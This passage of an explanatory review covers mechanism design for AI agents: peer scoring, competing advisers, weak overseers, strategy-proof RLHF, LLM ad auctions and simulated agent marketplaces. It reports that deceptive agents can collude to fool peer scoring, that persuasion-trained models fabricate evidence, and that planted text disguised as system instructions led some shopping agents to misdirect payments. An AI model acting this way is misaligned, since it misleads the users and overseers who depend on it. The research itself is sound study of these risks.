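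However, in their experiments with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants scored higher than honest ones when at least half the group was deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when half the group was deceptive, and results were mixed when three of the four were. Even then, a participant generally scored higher by answering honestly than by joining the deception. But their training method compares answers from different participants, so a deceptive majority could still make it reward wrong answers.

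Agents might also all swap the words "safe" and "unsafe", and their reports would still predict one another exactly as well. Han and colleagues cite a proof that peer scoring can't rule this out if the designer has no prior knowledge. A few updates with a known answer would expose the swap.

### Rewards that depend on disagreement

When agents have opposite biases, the designer can use one to correct the other. Suppose two agents each decide how much to spend on the same kind of job, and both know the right amount, θ. One wants to overspend and the other wants to underspend by the same amount. The designer knows that the biases are equal and opposite, but not how large they are or which agent has which.

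Bergemann and colleagues' coupled rewards take a simple form here. If D is the difference between the two spending decisions, each agent pays a penalty of

(1/(2η) − 1/2) × D²,

where the designer chooses a small number η. With η = 0.1, the penalty is 4.5D². If the biases are 0.3 and −0.3, the agents spend 0.03 too much and 0.03 too little in equilibrium, so their errors shrink by 90%. A smaller η shrinks them further. The disagreement that remains is 0.06, and dividing it by η gives 0.6, the gap between the two biases. The agents' behavior therefore reveals their biases, and the same rewards correct them in a single step.

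A penalty for disagreement makes agents agree, but they may agree on the wrong amount. Suppose the second agent's bias is always opposite to the first's and twice as large, such as 0.2 and −0.4. Heavy but equal penalties would make both agents spend about 0.1 too little. The designer has to penalize the second agent about twice as heavily as the first to bring them both to the right amount. Bergemann and colleagues show how to do this for any known relation in which one bias falls as the other rises.

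The designer must know how the two agents' biases are related, which is a demanding assumption when their aims are hidden. If the biases vary independently, a single disagreement can't reveal both. How best to couple the agents' rewards is an open problem. Two copies of the same model are likely to share a bias, in which case they would agree perfectly while both being wrong.

### Competition among misaligned advisers

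*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) also relies on biases that offset each other, but the user sets no rewards. The user consults several AI advisers, each with its own interest in the decision, and then decides alone.

Suppose a doctor chooses between two drugs, and each manufacturer provides an adviser. The patient would gain 5 from drug A and 8 from drug B. Each manufacturer cares about the patient, but also gains 4 if the doctor prescribes its own drug and loses 4 if she prescribes the other.

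| | Patient | Adviser from A | Adviser from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor prescribes A | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| The doctor prescribes B | 8 | 4 | 12 |

The average of the two advisers' payoffs always equals the patient's gain. If the doctor is about to prescribe the worse drug, telling her the truth must therefore raise at least one adviser's payoff. That adviser will tell her, so it can't be an equilibrium for both to mislead her.

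The general theorem requires only that some weighted average of the advisers' utilities, plus a constant, stay within ε of the user's own utility. In every equilibrium, the user then does at most 2ε worse than with one perfectly aligned adviser.

1. Any adviser could switch to the behavior of a perfectly aligned one. In equilibrium, none of them gains by doing so.
2. The result of the switch is the same whichever adviser makes it, so the weighted average of their utilities wouldn't rise either.
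3. That average differs from the user's utility by at most ε before the switch and at most ε after it, so the user can't be missing out on more than 2ε.

The second step holds if one honest adviser could tell the user everything she needs to choose well. It also holds if the user tries all the advisers and then relies only on the best one, which is closer to how companies choose a provider.

Unlike coupled rewards, this doesn't require anyone to know the advisers' biases. But it fails if all the advisers share the same bias. For example, if a patient would recover without treatment and both manufacturers profit from any prescription, neither has a reason to say that treatment is unnecessary. The theorem also assumes that advisers commit to a way of answering, and that the user understands it well enough to draw the right conclusions.

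Collina and colleagues tested whether a suitable average exists. They gave a language model up to 100 rephrased versions of an instruction and compared its ratings of ethical scenarios and films with a target set of ratings. They also compared several models' answers to opinion polls with those of real people. In every case, the best weighted average matched the target better than any single version or model. An average with freely chosen weights can't do worse than its best member, so only the size of the improvement is informative. Collina and colleagues call it substantial. When they simulated competition between advisers, the user did at least as well as the theorem predicts. Neither test used advisers that real companies had built to serve their own interests.

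### A weaker agent as overseer

A user who can't judge a strong agent might ask a weaker one to oversee it. In Bergemann and colleagues' version of the spending example, the overseer can't do the job itself and may also be biased, but it can tell how biased the strong agent is. The table shows the user's loss if the overseer wants to overspend by 0.1.

| What the overseer may do | Loss if the strong agent is unbiased | Loss if it overshoots by 0.3 |
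|---|---|---|
| Approve the agent, or reject it and spend 0.5 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Set its permissions | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Set its rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

An overseer with more power corrects more of the strong agent's bias but also introduces more of its own. Approval is best for the user if the strong agent is biased less than about 9% of the time, permissions are best between about 9% and 12%, and rewards are best above that.

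The user can do better by limiting which rewards the overseer may choose. The overseer states the strong agent's bias, and a fixed reward schedule corrects for exactly that amount. The schedule also allows two other spending amounts, one far too high and one far too low, which appeal to the strong agent only if the overseer misstates the bias. Suppose the high amount is 1.6 and the overseer understates the bias by 0.1 to get the overspending it wants. The overseer gains 0.009 on average from the jobs with θ below 0.9, but loses about 0.029 because the strong agent spends 1.6 on all the others. The overseer therefore tells the truth, and the user gets the right amount every time without knowing the overseer's exact bias.

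An overseer that made the same misstatement by mistake would cause the same overspending on one job in ten. The scheme therefore suits an overseer with doubtful aims but good judgment, while real overseers may well have good aims but poor judgment.

### Do models respond to rewards this way?

Bergemann and colleagues treat rewards as free and unlimited. This is more plausible for software than for people, who would refuse a bet with huge penalties or be unable to pay. But the rewards may have to be very large. If two types' beliefs about the other agent differ by only one percentage point, δ falls to 0.0002, and deterring a lie worth 10 requires a Λ of 50,000. A small error in the designer's estimate of those beliefs could then make lying the better choice.

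Larger scores also don't always create stronger incentives. Qiu and colleagues' training method uses only the ranking of the answers, so multiplying every score by 50,000 would leave the training data unchanged.

The theory also requires agents to have stable preferences. Bergemann and colleagues cite evidence that models' choices become more consistent as models grow, but they accept that measured preferences can depend on the prompt and suggest reading their results as applying to one prompt at a time. Announcing a reward may not be enough to change an agent's behavior. In the auction experiments, GPT-4o followed nearly the same plan under three different payment rules.

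Training does change behavior, though the result may not be what the designer wanted. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) examines models trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded only for changing a listener's beliefs, whether their arguments were true or false. After training, the models fabricated evidence more than four times as often per game as before, and the number of different misaligned strategies they used rose by more than 25%.

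In Collina and colleagues' model of competing advisers, the doctor knows how each adviser behaves, so one that invents evidence loses her trust. A real doctor who can't spot invented evidence might reward the most persuasive adviser instead. A company that trained its adviser to win such customers would give it much the same reward as in the persuasion experiment.

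## How can one AI system serve many people who may misstate what they want?

In most of the mechanisms so far, each user had their own agent. But often many people share one system, such as an office assistant, a chatbot that learns from thousands of people's ratings, or one whose answers several advertisers want to influence. If the system compromises between the wishes people report, each person may gain by misstating theirs.

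### Averages and medians

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla share an assistant that gives everyone answers of the same length. Their ideal lengths are 2, 5 and 9 sentences, and each is less satisfied the further the length is from their ideal. If the operator asks each person for their ideal length and uses the average, honest reports result in 5.33 sentences. Carla can report 20 instead, which raises the average to (2 + 5 + 20)/3 = 9, her ideal.

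The others can lie too. If reports must be between 0 and 20, Ana and Ben do best by reporting 0, and the most Carla can then get is 6.67 sentences, by reporting 20. These reports form an equilibrium that leaves Ana and Ben worse off than if everyone had been honest. If the highest permitted report were 27 or more, Carla would get her 9 sentences, so the result depends on a limit that has nothing to do with anyone's wishes.

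The operator can avoid this by using the median, or middle report, which is 5. Ben gets his ideal. Carla can't raise the median by reporting more than 9, and reporting less than 5 would move it away from her ideal. The same is true for Ana in the other direction. The median is strategy-proof because no one can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

Preferences are *single-peaked* when a person has one ideal point and is less satisfied the further the outcome is from it on either side. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin identified every strategy-proof rule for such preferences that treats people alike and uses only their reported ideals. Each rule takes the median of the n reports and n + 1 numbers that the designer fixed in advance. Rules that also never pick a setting when everyone prefers another use n − 1 fixed numbers. For example, if three people report 2, 5 and 9 and the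 fixed numbers are 4 and 4, the operator takes the median of 2, 4, 4, 5 and 9, which is 4. If the fixed numbers are 0 and 0, the operator always picks the lowest report. Novikov counts these *generalized median schemes* among the classical results of the field.

A median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. Suppose each sentence away from a person's ideal length costs Ana and Ben $1 but costs Carla $3. The median is still 5, even though that length costs the group $15 and a length of 9 would cost it $11. The operator can't give Carla's report more weight just because she says she cares more, since anyone could say that.

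Users lose more when the assistant has several settings. Suppose it can cover each of three topics at a depth from 0 to 1, and each of three users wants full depth on a different topic and none on the others. Two of the three reports on every topic are 0, so taking the median for each topic sets every depth to 0. If a user's loss is the sum of the squared distances from their ideal settings, everyone loses 1. A depth of ⅓ on every topic would reduce everyone's loss to ⅔.

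Taking the median separately for each setting can also stop being strategy-proof if what a person wants on one setting depends on another. Suppose Carla wants the assistant to search the web and cite its sources, but would rather have neither than searches without citations. Ana wants searches without citations, and Ben wants neither. If all three vote honestly on each feature, the assistant will search without citing sources, which is Carla's worst result. If she voted against searching, she would get neither feature, which she prefers.

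### Learning from what people do

In an *assistance game*, a machine tries to help a person whose aims it doesn't know, and learns those aims by watching the person's behavior instead of asking. A single person has no reason to mislead the machine, because they share the same goal. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to a machine that tries to maximize the combined satisfaction of several people. These people have different aims, and Gibbard's results on voting apply to their demonstrations as they do to ballots.

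One common method describes each demonstration by a few numbers, such as the time spent in each part of a building, and makes the machine's behavior match the average. In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) worked out how to exploit this. Suppose N people give demonstrations described by φ₁, …, φ_N, and person i wants the machine's behavior to be φ*. Person i should then come as close as possible to demonstrating

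Nφ* − Σ_{j≠i} φⱼ.

For Carla, this is 3 × 9 − (2 + 5) = 20, the same lie as before. She may not be physically able to give such an extreme demonstration, but a computer can quickly find the closest possible one, so the difficulty of the calculation offers no protection.

In a simulation from the first paper, a robot learned from two people moving around a 5-by-6 grid. When their aims overlapped, the second person did best by being honest. When the first person cared only about something that didn't matter to the second, the researchers' program found a route the second person could take to mislead the robot.

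Fickinger and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a real case. Tay learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016, and in less than a day pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks by sending it a great many extreme messages.

The pranksters lost nothing by teaching Tay things they didn't believe. But if people show a machine what they want through work that matters to them, misleading it makes their own results worse. Suppose every option is worth a whole number of points between 0 and M, and a person values a point from their own work β times as much as a point from the machine's. Doing anything other than their favourite option loses them at least 1 point from their own work, which counts as β, and can improve the machine's choice by at most M points. So if β is greater than M, everyone does best to work honestly, however the machine uses what it learns.

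This condition is demanding because people usually build such machines to do most of the work, yet with M = 10, their own work must matter to them more than ten times as much as the machine's. If the smallest difference between someone's favourite and another option is γ points, β must exceed M/γ.

A smaller β still helps. Suppose Ana votes for X, Ben votes for Y, and Carla values Z at 50 cents, X at 40 and Y at 10. The option with the most votes wins, and ties are broken at random. If Carla votes honestly for Z, the three-way tie is worth 33 cents to her on average, so she prefers to vote for X and get 40. Now suppose people vote by doing the option once themselves, and β is 1. Voting honestly then gives Carla 50 cents from doing Z and an average of 33 from the result, or 83 in total, while voting for X gives her 40 + 40 = 80. Fickinger and colleagues found that the share of all possible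 values for the three options that is open to manipulation falls from 1/3 to 1/9.

However, honest work may reveal only people's top choices. The machine would learn that Carla prefers Z but not that she likes X almost as much, so it might miss a good compromise. The first paper suggests letting people take turns operating the machine in a way that also gives them a reason to reveal their other preferences.

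### How one rater can pull a model

People who only rate a machine's answers can mislead it more easily. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, raters compare pairs of answers, a program uses these comparisons to estimate how much the raters value different answers, and developers train a model to give answers with a high estimated value. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues studied what happens when raters care about the resulting model and choose their ratings to influence it.

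In a version of their example, a model can answer in style A or style B. Ana cares only about brevity, and Ben cares only about caution. Ana pretends to dislike caution by favoring the less cautious of any two equally brief answers.

| Style | Brevity | Caution | Ana's true value | Ana's reported value | Ben's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

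With honest ratings, A has the higher total, 1.00 against 0.75. With Ana's false ratings, the totals are 0.50 for A and 0.75 for B, so the developers train the model to use B. Ana gains 0.25 and Ben loses 0.50. A rater can also manipulate training that aims to satisfy the least satisfied rater, by pretending to be that person.

A single liar can do much more damage than this. Suppose nine raters value style A at 1 and style B at 0, while Ana values A at 0 and B at 0.01. Style B also uses many emoji, which nobody cares about. If the highest value a rater can express is 10, Ana can pretend to love emoji so that B appears to be worth 10 to her. B then beats A by 10 to 9, although its true total is 0.01.

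Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that full protection against misreporting can greatly reduce the value raters get. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies that a strategy-proof training method must in effect either follow one rater or choose between two fixed options. In the worst case, where raters have different favourites but share a good second choice, k raters then get at most 1/k of the best possible value, however many ratings are collected.

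### A median for ratings

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the model can combine any level of one feature with any level of another. Their method then has three steps:

1. Estimate from each rater's comparisons how much weight the rater gives to each feature, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across raters. The margins of error turn this into a range of possible medians.
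3. Choose the model behavior that does best under the least favorable medians in that range.

If the estimates were exact, the method would amount to a majority vote on whether to have as much or as little of each feature as possible. A rater could then gain nothing by lying about which features they like. With real data, an estimation error can flip a vote, which leaves a small incentive to lie. The possible gain from lying is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The comparisons must also cover everything the model might learn to do, not just the best behavior.

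According to their bounds, the loss in average value has one part that falls as √(d/k) and another that grows as k√(d/n). Going from 10 to 100 raters reduces the first part by about two thirds, but each rater would have to supply 100 times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing.

Two assumptions limit these results. Ana and Ben's model doesn't satisfy the first, because its only styles trade brevity against caution. For the first part of the loss to vanish, the median weight must also approach the average weight as raters are added. That is reasonable if preferences are spread evenly around the average, but not in general. If 60% of raters give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it +3, the average is +0.6, so the group would benefit from the feature, but the median stays at −1 however many raters are added.

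### Paying for influence over training

Payments let people express how much they care. Suppose Ana and Ben represent two companies that fine-tune one model together, and that a value of 1 in the table above is worth $1,000. Under the VCG mechanism, they choose style A. Ana's company pays nothing, because Ben's company would have chosen A anyway. Ben's company pays $250, because its participation reduces the value Ana's company gets from $750 to $500. If Ana's company lies to get style B, it must pay the $500 that Ben's company loses. That would leave Ana's company with $250 instead of $500, so it no longer benefits from lying.

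*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) shows that in most circumstances groups have a reason to misreport their preferences if there are no payments. A group can understate how much it likes its less preferred answers so that the model gives its favourite ones more often. A group could also overstate its size, which is a separate problem that resembles the use of false names.

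Payments make more sense for a few companies than for thousands of individual raters, and Kleine Buening and colleagues consider them impractical in many real applications.

### An auction for the next word

Advertisers may want to influence a single piece of text rather than a whole model. A language model writes one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one at random, and repeats this with the longer text. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, proposed an auction that takes place at every token. Each advertiser supplies a language model, which states the probabilities it would like, and a single bid. If advertiser i bids bᵢ and wants the probabilities pᵢ, the next token comes from the blend

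q = (b₁p₁ + … + bₙpₙ) / (b₁ + … + bₙ).

Suppose an airline and a resort share an advertisement, and the next word will be "flight" or "beach". The airline bids 3 cents and the resort 1 cent, so the airline's wishes get three quarters of the weight.

| | "flight" | "beach" |
|---|---|---|
| Airline's wish | 80% | 20% |
| Resort's wish | 10% | 90% |
| Blend | 62.5% | 37.5% |

An advertiser's preferences over blends are hard to determine. If it wants two tokens to have probabilities of 60% and 40%, it isn't clear whether it would rather have 50% and 50% or 80% and 20%. But it should prefer 70% and 30% to 80% and 20%, because both probabilities are then closer to the levels it wants, without passing them. Dütting and colleagues assume only comparisons of this kind. They require the blending rule to satisfy *monotonicity*, which means that a higher bid must never give an advertiser a blend that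 is worse in this sense. As its bid rises, tokens it wants more of must not become less likely, tokens it wants less of must not become more likely, and no probability may pass the level it wants.

The weighted average above satisfies this condition, but averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, another natural way to blend models, does not. Suppose one advertiser wants three tokens to have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and another wants 50%, 10% and 40%. With equal bids, averaging the logarithms gives the first token a probability of 56%, although both advertisers want 50%. Either advertiser could bring it closer to 50% by bidding almost nothing.

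When the rule is monotone, a version of the second-price payment works. The auctioneer draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and picks "beach" if the blend gives it a probability above r, and "flight" otherwise. For a given r, there is a lowest bid that gets the airline "flight". If the airline bids at least that much, it pays this lowest bid, and otherwise it pays nothing.

| Random number r | Lowest bid that gets "flight" | Word when the airline bids 3 cents | Airline pays |
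|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | "flight" | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 cents | "flight" | 0.40 cents |
| 0.50 | 1.33 cents | "flight" | 1.33 cents |
| 0.30 | 6 cents | "beach" | 0 |

In the top row, the resort's own model would have written "flight", so the airline pays nothing for it. In the bottom row, the resort pays 0.50 cents, the lowest bid that gets it "beach" against the airline's 3 cents. If Q(b) is the total probability of the tokens an advertiser wants more of when it bids b, its average payment is

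∫₀ᵇ [Q(b) − Q(x)] dx.

This comes to 0.45 cents for the airline and 0.08 cents for the resort.

The rule protects against advertisers manipulating their bids, but not against them misstating their wishes. A blend is a weighted average, so Carla's trick works here too. If the airline claims to want "flight" with certainty, the blend gives that word a probability of 77.5%, much closer to the 80% the airline really wants. Its average payment rises to 0.57 cents, but the result may well be worth the extra money. Dütting and colleagues assume that the auctioneer knows each advertiser's true model. They argue that advertisers could hardly profit from misstating it, because advertisers can't foresee how a change in the next word's probability would affect the finished text.

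They tried the auction on a modified version of Google's Bard model. An advertisement for the fictitious Alpha Airlines and Beta Resort named both companies when the airline's bid was between 40% and 75% of the total, and only the resort when the airline's bid was 25%. Advertisements for competing hotels were harder to combine. When the Gamma Hotel and the Beta Resort bid roughly equal amounts, the model mixed up their names and advertised a "Gamma Resort" and a "Beta Hotel".

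### Advertisements inside answers

Dütting and colleagues designed their auction for a space set aside for advertising. Several later auctions instead place advertisements inside a chatbot's answers, and some give advertisers stronger guarantees. In *Token-Level Advertising* (2026), truthful reporting is a best choice at every step of the text. The mechanism picks advertisers partly at random, which lowers total value by at most β log N, where N is the number of advertisers and the designer sets β. With ten advertisers and β = 0.1, the loss is at most 0.23.

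*Truthful by Omission* (2026) deals with readers who stop at the first advertisement they click. Suppose an answer contains two advertisements, and a reader who reaches either one clicks it half the time. The first gets clicks from half of readers and the second from a quarter. If the platform leaves out the first advertisement a third of the time, each gets clicks from a third of readers. Removing the effect of order makes it practical to find the best assignment and charge VCG-style payments. The mechanism is truthful on average over its random choices and achieves at least half of the best possible value.

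That value is the advertisers' value from clicks, so the guarantee doesn't cover any losses to readers. *Position Auctions in AI-Generated Content* (2025) likewise defines welfare as the platform's revenue plus the advertisers' gains. Under such a definition, an auction can be efficient even if it makes the answers worse.

*Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the reader's satisfaction into account. In its example, a visitor to a food court asks a chatbot for something spicy. The chatbot can mention a Thai restaurant neutrally alongside a competitor, or insist that the Thai restaurant is the best choice and that the visitor will regret skipping it. Suppose the values are as follows.

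| Answer | Restaurant's value | Visitor's value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Neutral mention | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Pushy mention | 5 | 1 | 6 |

A platform that counted only the restaurant's value would choose the pushy answer, while one that also counted the visitor's would choose the neutral one. Under the VCG mechanism, the restaurant would pay for the harm to the visitor, which is 1 for a neutral mention and 5 for a pushy one. It would therefore gain 2 from the first and nothing from the second, and have no reason to exaggerate. But the payment goes to the platform, so the visitor gets a slightly worse answer and no compensation.

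The visitor also doesn't report anything. A language model estimates how satisfied visitors would be, and people can check its estimates from time to time. Because generating and evaluating sample answers is slow, the platform searches for the best settings for the average visitor only once an hour or once a day. The search may miss the best settings, so the mechanism is only approximately strategy-proof. For a similar problem, *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) limits how much an advertiser can gain by lying. If the platform's estimates of the advertiser's value and of how well an advertisement fits the text are off by at most ε_V and ε_C, the gain is at most 2(ε_V + ε_C) times the largest possible value. With both errors at 0.05 and a largest value of $1, that is 20 cents, so the guarantee is weak unless the estimates are accurate.

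*Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) takes a simpler approach. Ordinary content, such as a Wikipedia page, competes with the advertisements for each part of the answer, and an advertisement appears only if it increases total welfare. This gives the reader some protection, but how much depends on the platform's estimate of the ordinary content's value. A platform that earns money from advertisements has a reason to set that estimate low.

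These auctions also require communication and computation to run. *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) objects that the token auction requires advertisers to communicate their preferences for every token. *LLM-Auction* (2025) notes that some later designs, which take more account of context, need additional computation for each advertiser or candidate answer.

### Consensus statements without payments

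A citizens' assembly writing a joint statement can't auction influence over the text. In the Habermas Machine, a language model drafts several statements and participants vote on them. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object that the model's drafts still limit what people can vote on, so they build fairness into the writing itself. As in the token auction, a language model represents each participant, for example by working from an opinion the participant has written. A statement's value to a participant is the probability that this model would write it.

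Blair and Larson's first method chooses a statement by lottery, with probabilities that maximize the product of the participants' average values. Suppose Ana and Ben value statement X at 1 and Y at 0, while Carla values X at 0 and Y at 1. If X has probability p, the product is p × p × (1 − p), which is highest at p = ⅔. Always choosing X would give a higher total value, but Carla would get nothing. She could fairly object that she is a third of the group and would do better if she controlled a third of the probability. Their lottery is always in the *core*, which means it leaves no person or group with such an objection.

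The method has to compare every possible statement, so it is practical only for very short ones. The test used four tokens with three options each, which makes 81 possible statements. With 50 tokens and the same three options each, there would be about 7 × 10²³.

For a single longer statement, they search for the text with the highest value to the participant who likes it least. In their experiments, these statements suited the least satisfied participant better than those from other methods, including the Habermas Machine.

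Neither kind of fairness gives participants a reason to be honest. Suppose Ana values X at 1 and Ben values Y at 1, neither values the other's favourite at all, and both value a compromise Z at 0.8. If both are honest, the lottery always chooses Z. If Ana writes her opinion so that Z seems worth only 0.3 to her, the lottery chooses X 29% of the time and Z otherwise. Her average value rises from 0.80 to 0.86, while Ben's falls to 0.57. An assembly with an odd number of members could prevent this by choosing the median favourite, but only if the drafts fit on a single scale and everyone prefers drafts closer to their own position.

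## Does a system that works for the agents serve the people behind them?

A mechanism can have every property proved for it and still leave people badly off. A person's agent may pursue the wrong aim or lose to a more capable agent. Money may be a poor measure of what people need, whoever sets the mechanism's goal may choose a bad one, and the operator may cheat.

### Two cars and two passengers

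Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study situations in which each user leaves all decisions to one agent. Every outcome then has two sets of payoffs, one for the agents and one for the users. In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car gets 6 points for the motorway and 2 for the beach road. If both choose the same road, each loses points to congestion, 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road.

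| | Second car takes the motorway | Second car takes the beach road |
|---|---|---|
| First car takes the motorway | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| First car takes the beach road | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 6 points in total. If they split up, they would get 8.

Suppose Ana rides in the first car and shares its preferences, while Ben rides in the second and would rather see the sea. He values the beach road at 6 and the motorway at 2, with the same losses from congestion. When both cars take the motorway, Ana gets 3 and Ben gets −1. Cooperation between the cars might not help Ben. The cars get a total of 8 points whichever way they split up, but the passengers get a total of 12 if Ana's car takes the motorway and only 4 if Ben's does.

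If Ben's car had his preferences, it would take the beach road, and the cars wouldn't need to cooperate. But if Ben wanted the motorway too, a car that served him perfectly would join Ana's in the traffic jam. The cars would then have to cooperate to raise the total from 6 to 8.

Sourbut and colleagues call these the problems of *control* and *cooperation*. They split each into alignment and capability and measure all four on a scale from 0 to 1.

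| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Control | how well an agent's preferences match its user's | how close the agent comes to its best reply, starting from its worst |
| Cooperation | how well each agent's preferences match the total for all agents | how close the agents come to the best total, starting from the worst equilibrium |

If the two cars agreed to split up on half of their trips, they would average 7 points in total. That is halfway between 6 and 8, so their capability for cooperation would be 0.5.

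Sourbut and colleagues proved an upper limit on how much users can lose compared with their best outcome. The limit rises as agents become less aligned with their users, make more mistakes or cooperate less well. In simulations of small random games, they held three of their four measures of alignment and capability at 0.9 and varied the fourth. The users' average welfare rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, but this may be because coordination is easy in games with only about ten outcomes.

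Even agents that are perfectly aligned, capable and cooperative may not produce the greatest total value for their users, because they may weigh the users unequally. Suppose plan X is worth $6 to Ana and plan Y is worth $4 to Ben. If Ana's agent counts each dollar as one point and Ben's counts it as two, Y scores 8 points and X scores 6, even though X is worth more in dollars and each agent ranks the plans exactly as its user does.

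The cause of a bad result can be hard to identify. Sourbut and colleagues found that capability is much harder than alignment to estimate from limited data, because agents that always act together don't reveal how well each would do alone. Users can also cause poor alignment themselves, for example when a bidder misstates to their own agent how much they value an item. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) point out that an agent that delegates to sub-agents can't see everything they have read or how they reached their conclusions, so it may not notice when they stop serving its aims.

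### A simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a market built by researchers at Microsoft, tests agents that shop for people. The agents of 100 customers search for businesses, exchange messages with the agents of 300 restaurants or contractors, receive proposals and pay. A restaurant customer wants one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as live music. An order that meets every requirement is worth twice the average price of its dishes, and any other order is worth nothing. If the dishes cost $11 on average, an agent that pays $10 for the right order gains its customer $12. If the customer wanted live music and the restaurant has none, the customer loses $10.

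When the market gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total for customers. With an ordinary text search, the results were worse, but the stronger models still beat a strategy of buying from the cheapest business with the right menu.

The agents chose worse when they were given more search results. Increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced the customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could choose from.

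The agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market. At the low end, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors still chose the third proposal only 13% of the time. A business could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by making a better offer. The strongest models showed almost no preference for businesses at the top of the search results, so an operator might reduce the bias toward first proposals by holding all proposals until a deadline and delivering them together.

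Some businesses in the experiment tried to manipulate the agents with invented awards, fake reviews or text disguised as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to the business that had planted the instructions. Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to the agents' mistakes, not to conflicting aims. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

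An agent may also fail to leave a bad market, in which case voluntary participation does not protect its user. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates markets in which customers depend on better-informed experts. In some of these markets, the customers' agents kept going to the experts despite earning less on average than they would have by staying out.

### A market with real goods

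Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) let agents trade things that people owned. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each employee had $100 to spend. Their agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack for a week, without asking their users to approve anything.

The company ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The deals in one of the Opus-only markets were real. Agents in that market agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

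Users with weaker agents did worse. In the mixed markets, the same person completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku (p = 0.001). Across all four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12, so these are large differences. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

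The employees mostly didn't notice the difference between the models. They rated the fairness of deals on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its results, so a user with a weak agent couldn't compensate with tougher instructions.

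The participants were volunteers from one company trading with their colleagues, and all the Haiku deals were simulated. But because the models were randomly assigned, they probably caused most of the difference. Anthropic notes that *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), in which agents negotiated over real consumer products, reached similar conclusions about model size. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) reports that earlier research also found that agents sometimes overspent or agreed to unreasonable deals.

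An operator who looks only at efficiency would miss part of this harm. When Haiku overpays by $2.45, the seller's user receives the money, so the total value stays the same.

### When dollars stand in for needs

An efficient mechanism measures value by what people would pay. Suppose two users need the computing cluster's slot tonight. One earns $10,000 a month and would give up 1% of it for the slot. The other earns $1,000 and would give up 5%. In a second-price auction, honest agents bid $100 and $50, so the richer user wins and pays $50. The auction has worked as designed, but if share of income is the better measure of need, the slot goes to the user who needs it less.

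A designer can correct for this without losing strategy-proofness. Under the weighted rules in Roberts's theorem, the designer could count the poorer user's dollars ten times. That user's $50 then counts as $500 and beats the other's $100. The poorer user pays $10, the lowest value that would still have won. However, the designer must learn people's incomes from a source other than their agents, or every agent would claim that its user was poor.

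The designer could also give everyone an equal number of credits that can't be bought with money. Bids would then show which slots matter most to each person, regardless of wealth. But because a credit has no fixed value outside the system, an agent would have to work out what each one could get it later, and bidding honestly would no longer be simple.

*Magentic Marketplace* measures total welfare in a way that favors people who spend more. It values an order at twice the average price of its dishes, so if customers pay the average price, satisfying one who wants a $40 meal adds four times as much to total welfare as satisfying one who wants a $10 meal. This is harmless when comparing shopping agents, but a platform that used the same measure to decide whom to serve first would put the expensive orders first.

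If stronger models cost more, richer users can outbid others and also buy agents that negotiate better prices. Anthropic raises the possibility that such differences between agents could compound existing inequality, but its experiment assigned models at random and so didn't test this.

### People who aren't in the mechanism

Efficiency also measures only the value to participants. Suppose two delivery companies bid for the right to land a drone at night, and the right is worth $8 to one and $5 to the other. The first wins and pays $5. If the neighbours lose sleep they value at $12 because of the noise, everyone together is $4 worse off than if no drone had landed.

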